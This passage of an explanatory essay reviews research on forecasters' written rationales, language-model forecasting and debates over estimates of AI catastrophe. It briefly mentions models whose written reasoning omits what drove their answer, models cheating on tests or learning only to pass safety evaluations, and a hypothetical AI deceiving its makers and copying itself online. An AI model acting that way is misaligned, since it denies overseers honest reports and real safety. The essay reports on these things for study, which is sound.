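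Whether the benefit to readers outweighs the writer's own loss depends on how many readers she has. The reasoning group's comments produced 2.4 more changes per 100 readings than the accuracy group's. If each change improves a reader's score by 0.1 on average, that is an extra gain of 0.0024 per reading. A member of the reasoning group lost about 0.018 on her own forecasts, so if she wrote one comment per question, she would need about eight readers to make up for it. An adviser who writes for a single minister would therefore do more good by being accurate herself, but one whose reports go to fifty analysts might do more good by explaining herself well. Someone who averages the group's forecasts without reading the comments gets no benefit and is left with the larger pooled loss of 0.053.

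This calculation assumes that good forecasters will share what they know. In the tournament, people in the reasoning group earned points for sharing, but elsewhere it is often voluntary. In *Knowledge Sharing*, an experiment presented at a 2022 accounting conference, people who produced more were more willing to share their knowledge when they were held accountable for outcomes, and less willing when they were held accountable for process. Their confidence in their own performance seemed to explain this. An organisation that grades only reasoning might therefore hear less from the people with the best results.

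Scoring people on both reasoning and accuracy seems to avoid most of the trade-off. The combined group's comments had about 70% of the reasoning group's advantage in changing readers' forecasts, and its members were about as accurate as people scored on accuracy alone. Editors who publish rationales alongside forecasts have good reason to score both, at least for questions that close soon enough to score.

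## What forecasters' written reasons reveal about their accuracy

Readers may wait a year to find out whether a forecast was right, but they can read its rationale immediately. If accurate forecasters write differently from inaccurate ones, rationales could help readers decide whom to believe. Researchers can look for such differences in the hundreds of thousands of rationales that forecasting tournaments have collected for forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

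### What accurate forecasters write

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) predicted that accurate forecasters would refer to comparison classes more often and show more dialectical complexity, the degree to which a text weighs conflicting considerations. An earlier manuscript, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, explains how they tested these predictions.

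They used software to score the texts. To detect comparison classes, they took 100 questions and chose two rationales for each, one that used a comparison class and one that didn't. They trained a program to tell the two kinds apart by their words, and "year", "last", "average" and "below" were among the most informative. The program estimates the probability that a new rationale contains a comparison class. On over 300 further rationales, its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with one researcher's ratings.

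They measured complexity with an existing program that gives scores from 1 to 7. Signs of opposing ideas, such as "however", raise the score for dialectical complexity. Phrases that add support to the same side, such as "in addition", raise the score for elaborative complexity. A third score, for integrative complexity, combines the two.

One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile between June and September 2019. A forecaster whose explanation scored 1.5 for integrative complexity wrote that the country had fired short-range missiles in May, wasn't afraid of testing, and would probably test again to show its independence. Another, whose explanation scored 4, described a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, and noted that medium-range tests in 2017 had brought the American president to negotiate. She thought North Korea might try this again now that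 he was distracted, but that too much attention could cause trouble with China, so a launch was possible but not very likely.

The first study covered 485 people who wrote 27,507 rationales in a 2019 tournament. They came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with the consensus's score on the same day, then averaged the differences for each person. Accuracy correlated 0.20 with dialectical complexity, 0.18 with the use of comparison classes and 0.12 with word count. The second study covered 1,948 forecaster-years (each one person's record in one season) from the tournament in which Chang and colleagues ran their accountability experiment. In that study, accuracy correlated 0.28 with dialectical complexity and 0.32 with the use of comparison classes.

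These correlations are modest. Of two forecasters picked at random from the second study, the one who uses more comparison classes will be more accurate about 60% of the time, assuming both measures are roughly normally distributed. For dialectical complexity in the first study, the figure is 56%.

Longer rationales also tend to get higher scores. In the first study, word count correlated more than 0.70 with the comparison-class score and with all three complexity scores. By a rough calculation, length explains only part of the relationship between these scores and accuracy. Allowing for it reduces the correlation with accuracy from 0.20 to about 0.16 for dialectical complexity, and from 0.18 to about 0.14 for comparison classes.

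Forecasters' descriptions of their own reasoning were less informative about their accuracy than the text they wrote. In the final season, ticking the box for comparison classes correlated 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's score of the text.

### Which findings held up

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The accurate forecasters wrote more, averaging 69 words compared with 47. They also made more uncertain statements, quoted outside sources more often, and wrote more about the past and less about the present and future. A program given only a person's written reasons classified them into the correct group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to about 65% with 1,000 people in each group,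 which includes nearly everyone, because less extreme groups are harder to tell apart.

Karvetski and colleagues checked several of these findings in their own two studies.

| Accurate forecasters… | 2019 tournament | Earlier tournament |
|---|---|---|
| write more | Yes | Yes |
| refer more to the past | Yes | Yes |
| refer less to the future | Yes | Yes |
| use more tentative words, such as "perhaps" | Yes | No |
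| use more quotations | No | Yes |
| say "I" more | No | Yes |

The finding about uncertainty is the least dependable. Zong and colleagues themselves found the opposite in 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. An analyst's more accurate predictions came with fewer uncertain statements than her less accurate ones. They suggest that good forecasters may be less certain in general, while each forecaster is more often right when she feels sure. Analysts who expressed more uncertainty made smaller errors on average (a correlation of −0.24 between uncertainty and error), but with only 19 analysts this could easily be due to chance.

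If they are right, an editor choosing between two forecasters might prefer the one who writes "perhaps" more often. But when comparing two forecasts by the same person, the editor should put more trust in the one that person seems surer of.

### Picking out good forecasts

Language models can assess reasoning better than crude word counts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the earlier tournament for 60 patterns, such as reasoning from past frequencies, relying on gut feeling or oversimplifying. They combined these scores into one, using the weights that best predicted accuracy in other parts of the data.

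This score correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. For older methods of text analysis, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. The correlations for single forecasts are low partly because a well-reasoned forecast can still turn out badly by chance.

The score was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score and compared each forecast with the median of the most recent ones by other people. In the lowest group, Brier scores were on average 0.26 worse than the median's, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the third-lowest group, they were 0.08 worse, and accuracy rose little in the groups above it. An editor could use such a score to discard the weakest rationales, but it wouldn't help much in choosing among the rest.

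GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of the events of 2011 to 2015, which could have influenced its scoring. The researchers therefore applied the same weights to a new experiment whose questions closed in summer 2025, well after the training data ends. The correlations were nearly as high. People had also rated the rationales in both data sets, so the researchers could compare the model with them.

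| Correlation with accuracy | GPT-4o's combined score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Human raters gave too much weight to length. In the tournament, the square root of a rationale's word count correlated 0.62 with its average rating but was almost unrelated to the forecast's accuracy. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was one of the clearest signs of an inaccurate forecast. They often disagreed with each other, and two people's ratings of the same rationales correlated only 0.33 on average.

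This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is a better judge than people. It saw the forecaster's probability, while the tournament's raters saw only the text, so they couldn't check whether the probability matched the rationale, which was one of the most useful patterns. The researchers had also fitted the weights on GPT-4o's scores to past accuracy but used the human ratings unadjusted. Finally, the raters were judging how useful a comment was, and a rationale can be useful because it contains a good source, even if the writer draws the wrong conclusion from it.

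Both kinds of score also depend on what a forecaster happens to write down. In *FORECAST2023*, Górska, Lawrence and Reed (2024) marked up the structure of the arguments in a set of rationales. Researchers could use the markup for a more detailed comparison, such as testing whether forecasts are more accurate when each claim has support.

An editor who has a forecaster's record should rely mainly on that. In the tournament, accuracy in one season correlated 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the score based on rationales. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed more than 40 ways to identify skilled forecasters and also ranked past accuracy above anything people do or write. They add that such findings are correlational, so they are more useful to tournament organisers than to forecasters who want to improve.

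### Whether writing improves the forecast

Forecasters who wrote at least ten rationales in a season were 0.13 standard deviations more accurate than the average forecaster, and those who wrote at least one were 0.06 more accurate. Writing may have helped them, or keener forecasters may have written more. A forecaster who reads twenty articles and writes a careful paragraph will probably be more accurate than one who reads two and writes a single line, but requiring a paragraph from the second won't make her read more.

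The evidence on length supports the second explanation. People who wrote longer rationales were more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), but across single forecasts the correlation between length and accuracy was below 0.01. Luck weakens every correlation for single forecasts, but the correlation for GPT-4o's combined score was still over a third as strong, while the one for length almost disappeared. This suggests that good forecasters tend to write more, not that writing more about a question leads to a better answer.

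Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues also estimated how the tournament's various conditions affected both length and accuracy, compared with untrained people working alone.

| | Extra words per rationale | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 | 0.09 |
| Working in a team | 9 | 0.18 |
| Belonging to an elite team of past top performers | 26 | 0.23 |
| Process accountability | 21 | 0.04 |

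If writing more were what made people accurate, process accountability should have helped more than training or teamwork. Instead it produced the smallest gain, and even that is doubtful. Among trained people working alone in the final season, those graded only on their reasoning wrote 62 words on average and scored 0.00, while those not graded on it wrote 46 words and scored 0.01. In teams, the corresponding figures were 73 words and 0.18, and 54 words and 0.21. The small gain in the table may therefore reflect differences between seasons, or the people graded on both reasoning and accuracy. (The figure for elite teams isn't a pure effect either, since the organisers chose their members for being accurate.)

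Training can change both what forecasters write and how accurate they are. The course described by Chang and colleagues taught people to use comparison classes and also improved their accuracy. This would produce a correlation between writing about comparison classes and accuracy even if the writing did nothing by itself. Someone could learn to look up how often presidents fall from power, and forecast better as a result, without writing the answer down.

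Karvetski, Huang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by comparing 214 new forecasters who had been randomly assigned to training with 199 who had not. The trained group wrote longer rationales, with more statistical reasoning and more facts, but the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. So people can learn to write like good forecasters without becoming measurably more accurate. Training may still have improved accuracy, since a rough 95% interval for its effect runs from 0.18 standard deviations worse to 0.20 better. The analysis also covered only people who went on to write enough rationales, and training may have influenced who did.

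A direct test would randomly require rationales from some forecasters and not others. No published experiment seems to have done this in a forecasting tournament. The experiment with lawyers randomly asked some of them for reasons why they might lose, but each lawyer made only one prediction. A tournament could instead have every forecaster write rationales for a random half of her questions. If writing rationales improved forecasts by 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 6,300 forecasts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need more in practice, because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The earlier tournament collected over 400,000 rationales, so a test of this size is feasible.

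In the closest existing test, Paul Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), people could adjust statistical business forecasts to allow for special events. Previous research had found that people often change reliable forecasts unnecessarily. For example, a manager might raise a sales forecast from 100 units to 110 because last month was good. In one condition, people had to record a reason for each change, and this requirement improved accuracy.

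But accuracy also improved when people had to explicitly request a change to the forecast but gave no reason for it, so the benefit may have come from discouraging needless changes rather than from thinking through reasons. Requiring a reason for changes might also help a forecaster who starts from a good comparison class. For example, if 5% of similar presidents fell from power within a year, having to record a reason for any other number could stop her from raising it to 15% arbitrarily. The requirement would help less if she had no reliable starting point.

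### Whether other people's reasons help

A rationale can also improve the forecasts of people who read it. Suppose an editor thinks a president has a 10% chance of losing power, and two forecasters both tell him 20%. If they have seen different evidence, each piece strong enough to move him from 10% to 20%, he should combine the two pieces and raise his forecast to 36%. If they have read the same newspaper report, he should stop at 20%. He can learn which case he is in by reading their rationales, but not from the numbers alone.

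*Tell Me Why* (2025) builds a mathematical model around this advantage. Experts take turns reporting a probability and a rationale to a supervisor, who states her own probability after each report. The supervisor's forecasts are more accurate when the experts give rationales, but experts have no natural incentive to write them because doing so takes time and effort. The proposed solution is to pay each expert according to how much her report improves the supervisor's forecast, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. If a report moves the supervisor from 30% to 15% and the event doesn't happen, the expert earns ln(0.85) − ln(0.70), or about 0.19. If it does happen, she loses about 0.69.

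That is a theoretical result about ideal reasoners. Real readers may be swayed by a long or fluent rationale, as the human ratings suggest. To find out whether reasons help real readers, researchers need to compare people who see only other people's forecasts with people who also see the reasons. In group procedures such as the Delphi method, people give anonymous estimates, see feedback from the group and then revise, and that feedback can include reasons or leave them out.

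The tournament evidence mostly doesn't separate the effect of seeing other people's reasons from the effect of seeing their numbers. Random assignment to teams improved accuracy by about twice as much as training did, but team members shared both numbers and reasons, and may also have divided up the research or encouraged each other to update. In the first season, people in one condition could see the distribution of others' forecasts but couldn't communicate. Comparing them with the teams would be useful, but Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues left that condition out of their analysis. In the accountability experiment, readers who changed their forecasts after reading a comment usually improved them, but no group saw only the numbers.

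The 2025 experiment that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues used to check their scores may provide better evidence. Its 3,143 participants first made forecasts alone, then rated how much other people's rationales helped them revise those forecasts. The experiment mainly tested how group size and information sharing affect accuracy, but the full results were still unpublished in June 2026. The rationales that participants found helpful came with somewhat more accurate forecasts, so readers had some ability to recognise good forecasts.

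### Language models that reason before forecasting

The experiment missing for people is easy to run on language models, because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without written reasoning. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many different instructions this way. Telling models to reason step by step improved their Brier scores by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior probability and adjusting it for each piece of evidence) made the scores 0.03 worse.

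One possible explanation is that the models had to invent a strength for each piece of evidence, and the errors multiplied. If a model overstates the strength of three pieces of evidence by half each, the odds come out 3.4 times too high, and an event with a 10% chance appears to have a 27% chance. People who follow the same procedure could make the same mistake.

Thinking before answering seems to help newer models more because they have had practice at reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models predict which research ideas will succeed. Qwen3, a model trained to reason, did about 5 percentage points better when it thought before answering. GPT-5 also improved with more thinking, but with diminishing gains. Llama 3.1, which was only told to reason first, fell from 30.0% correct to 27.4%.

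Results differed on a second set of questions, where reasoning before answering raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3% and Qwen3's from 2.7% to 20.1%. Scores as low as 2.7% suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer, so these gains may not reflect better judgment. After further training on the task, a version of Qwen3 that answered directly got 63.4% right, while four versions that reasoned first got between 56.5% and 67.5%. Accuracy therefore depended more on how researchers trained the model to reason than on whether it reasoned.

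*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the answers a model gave when forced to respond immediately with those it usually gave after written reasoning. They matched on 67% of questions. Reasoning mostly made the model more consistent in giving an answer it already favoured. It improved accuracy slightly, mainly on hard questions the model could still answer, and hardly changed its stated confidence.

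In 119 cases, the model's written reasoning also left out what had shifted its forecast. The researchers could still detect the shift with a probe, which estimates a model's forecast from its internal activity. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't observe people's thinking directly, so they had to infer such omissions by comparing groups. An editor reading a forecaster's rationale can't observe her thinking either, and even a rationale that scores well on every measure may leave out the consideration that produced her forecast.

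## Should estimates of AI catastrophe come with stated arguments?

Some people who study artificial intelligence estimate the probability, often called "p(doom)", that it will cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first estimates from 22 well-informed people ranged from 0.0000001% to 65%. Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI development while experts disagree this much. One proposal is that they disregard any estimate that doesn't come with an argument others can inspect.

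### The case for requiring arguments

Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe should come with a clear account of the evidence and method behind them. Their case has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, or anything sufficiently like them.
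2. Without such a record, results can't show whether a forecaster has a skill she is unable to explain.
3. Other people can check an argument without waiting for results.
4. Governments owe people a justification for policies that restrict their freedom.
5. So estimates that guide such policies should come with arguments.

On the first step, Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison classes that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these tells us much about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate how often large asteroids hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can apply physics. A forecaster's record on elections doesn't help either, just as it would be no reason to believe her if she announced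 that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the second step with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score, and they conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

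That figure is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that 80,000 would be enough, and only the 800 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. Larger errors are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and if her estimates were right, the chance of that would be only

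0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So results can show that someone overestimates rare risks, provided there are hundreds of similar risks to test her on. AI catastrophe has no such comparison class. The second step therefore still holds, but it depends more on this lack than on the arithmetic.

The third step is only partly true. People can find faults in an argument before anyone knows the outcome. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a report on the risks of automated AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey that was too small and asked questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so this criticism didn't show that the risk was high.

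It is harder to check how much weight an argument deserves. Suppose a forecaster argues that a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each fairly likely given the ones before. A reader who takes "fairly likely" to mean 60% will put the chance of catastrophe at 0.6⁵, or about 8%, while one who takes it to mean 90% will get 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Both may accept every step and find no mistake in the logic, and nobody has the data to show which estimate is right.

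The fourth step concerns legitimacy, so it doesn't depend on whether arguments make forecasts more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone who publishes odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because people can ignore them. A company that loses money because the government restricts the release of AI models can't ignore the restrictions. It could reasonably object to a policy based only on an expert's hunch, even if the expert had good hunches.

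Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, makes a similar distinction. It considers near-comprehensive explanations appropriate for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mainly makes recommendations to the public, but not for all of its own decisions. On this view, a researcher can privately use an estimate of 10% to choose a project without giving an argument for it, but she must give one if she offers the same estimate to a minister as grounds for a law.

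The foundation nevertheless values analyses that let readers judge how far to trust them. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Reasoning Transparency*, explains to its staff and others how to write one. Readers should be able to find out how the writer collected and analysed any data. Muehlhauser also complains that scientific papers often cite whole books without page numbers or leave out how confident their authors are in each claim. Transparency of this kind is easier to provide than a complete argument. A forecaster could write that she is 70% sure governments will respond too slowly, and that this is only an impression from a few years of working with officials.

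Narayanan and Kapoor apply their demand unevenly. They say the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. That makes some sense if the only question is when a state may limit people's freedom. But a government that does nothing because an adviser says the risk is 0.01% also exposes people to danger without their consent. As one reader commented beneath the essay, uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that prediction needs an argument as much as any estimate of 20% does.

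Another reader asked what precautions forecasters assume when they give these numbers. The chance that a large asteroid will wipe out humanity is low partly because people would try to deflect it, so the low chance is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Likewise, someone who puts AI catastrophe at 5% may be assuming strict regulation or none. A minister can't use the number until she knows which, so even a forecaster with perfect judgment would have to state that assumption.

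### The case against requiring arguments

The opposing case starts from the experiments on reasons:

1. A good forecaster may know things that she can't put into words.
2. When people have to give reasons, they may rely too much on considerations that are easy to state.
3. They may also drift towards conclusions that their audience will accept.
4. So requiring arguments could make some estimates less accurate.

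The second step has some support from the basketball predictions and from the students who explained their taste in jam, but we can't use it to predict which way a forecast of AI catastrophe would move. The estimate might go up because it's easy to tell a story about a machine that deceives its makers and copies itself across the internet, or down because it's even easier to say that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it hasn't happened.

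Pressure to conform could also push estimates up or down. An adviser who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 15% may find she can defend only 3% to officials who regard the subject as science fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the reverse pressure among people who work on AI safety, and say that a high estimate has become a sign of identity and commitment there. If they are right, people already adjust their estimates to suit an audience even when they don't have to state arguments. Requiring arguments could reduce that pressure if the readers included outsiders with different views, but could increase it if the only readers were colleagues.

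The two cases are partly compatible, because a government might need a public justification even if asking for one made the forecast slightly worse. They conflict mainly over whether anyone has a skill at forecasting AI catastrophe that they can't put into words and that would be worth protecting.

### When to trust an unexplained judgment

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen, and when they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

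They regard intuition as a form of recognition. A fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because it resembles others he has seen, even if he can't say how. In their account, an expert doesn't need to know which cues she is using, but the cues must exist and she must have had a chance to learn them.

Long-term political forecasts fail this test, according to Kahneman and Klein. They cite Tetlock's 2005 finding that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. They argue that history is too complex to predict that far ahead, and ask how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. They may go slightly too far in treating such forecasts as practically impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a later study by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some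 kinds of question even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years.

AI catastrophe meets neither condition. No one has seen a case, so no one can have learned which signs precede it, and a forecaster who says 10% in 2026 may get no feedback in her lifetime. Her confidence is also a poor guide to her accuracy. Kahneman and Klein note that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Someone who has read fifty essays making the same argument about AI might therefore feel much surer than someone who has read one, without having much more evidence.

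Explaining a judgment can spoil a skill only if the person has one, and there is little reason to believe anyone has a skilled intuition about the overall probability of AI catastrophe. This greatly weakens the case against requiring arguments. But we should also doubt the arguments, because a person who has never learned how such predictions turn out has had no chance to learn which arguments about them tend to be right.

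Some of the judgments that go into an overall estimate may be more reliable than others. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are often skilled at one part of their job and not another. Auditors, for example, may do well with unpaid invoices but badly with signs of fraud. An AI researcher who has examined hundreds of models, and has usually found out within days whether her suspicions were right, may be good at sensing when a model is cheating on a test. Trusting that hunch would be reasonable even if she struggled to explain it. The same trust would not be justified for her estimate of the chance that governments would shut down a dangerous model. If she gives only a single figure for catastrophe, nobody can tell how much it depends on each kind of judgment.

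Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them himself. AI developers could make a similar mistake. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on safety tests. A developer whose models keep passing these tests may become more confident without getting better at recognising danger.

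### What happened when forecasters explained themselves

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most elaborate attempts to have people explain their estimates. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants worked together, wrote rationales and could earn money by persuading each other. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what others would say.

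| Median estimate for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Individuals disagreed even more than the two groups did. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Months of argument changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament's openness, but they also read the rationales as evidence of how little the forecasters knew. They found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

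Some critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. Most of the sceptics had impressed the researchers or other participants with their rationales. The other 11 participants were "concerned". They worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and the researchers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

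The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Members of the two groups debated online and met in pairs every two weeks, and at these meetings each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

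| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics: range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned: median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned: range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start. The arguments had less effect than this narrowing suggests. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policy, since governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a new understanding of a comparison class, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one whose estimate rose only because a typing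 error was corrected.

Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. They disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments weight, while the sceptics doubted that they could predict the future and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the assumption that the arrival of a more intelligent species often wipes out less intelligent ones.

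Stating reasons revealed that much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned was about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and what would happen when it did. The median sceptic put the date at 2450 and the median concerned participant at 2045. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause some very bad outcome within a thousand years, including outcomes less severe than extinction. A minister who saw only their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, 0.12% from the sceptics and 20% from the concerned, might have concluded that the sceptics expected AI to remain harmless.

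Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how far people's beliefs came from explicit arguments, from worldviews they found hard to articulate, or from motives unrelated to evidence. We can't tell from the experiment. If people's estimates had rested entirely on the arguments they gave, two months of objections might have moved them more, but each side may have found the other's objections weak. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That could reflect conformity, or it could be sensible, since a change of mind among people they trust would suggest that important evidence had appeared.

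Views often survive this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, even though, unlike people who disagree about human extinction, they could run experiments together on the question in dispute.

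People can change their estimates without becoming more accurate. If the true risk were 1%, moving from 25% to 20% would improve a forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.135 to 0.092, but if it were 50%, the same move would worsen her score from 0.625 to 0.68. Even if the two groups had agreed completely, they might have settled on the wrong number. The study also had no comparison group that saw only the other side's numbers, so we can't tell from it what the arguments contributed.

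Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-range forecasts can already be checked. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to results that occurred.

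Those failures are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI will develop, and perhaps the sceptics' date of 2450. They are a weaker reason to distrust estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because someone who misjudges when machines will solve hard mathematics problems can still be right about whether people will keep control of them.

### Reasons people can't give and reasons they withhold

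A forecaster who says "I can't tell you why" may be unable to put her reasons into words, may not be free to share them, or may have no good reasons. These cases look the same to an outsider but call for different responses.

Interviews sometimes draw out unspoken reasons. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers then asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which hadn't appeared in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, then used them to train new staff.

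An interviewer could try this with the AI researcher who senses when a model is cheating, by asking what she noticed the last few times. It worked with the nurses because they had real cases to recall and later found out whether each baby was ill. Nobody can recall a past AI catastrophe, so an interview about the overall estimate would probably produce theories instead of cues.

Someone who withholds reasons already has them in words or figures, but readers can't see them. In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for estimates of catastrophe because AI that helps to build its successors could leave people less time to make them safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about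 fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk METR was assessing. METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important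 evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Outsiders can still check part of the argument. Based on a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. So a reader who ignored the hidden evidence could still find a factor of two plausible, but would have less evidence for METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

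METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other people's scrutiny would be most useful in such cases. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued six weeks earlier that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. She thinks that publishing the evidence would help rival companies learn from each other's safety work, bring in scientists with less to gain from rapid progress, and show which evaluators are competent. Readers of the Anthropic assessment had to trust METR's judgment more than Cotra thinks outsiders should.

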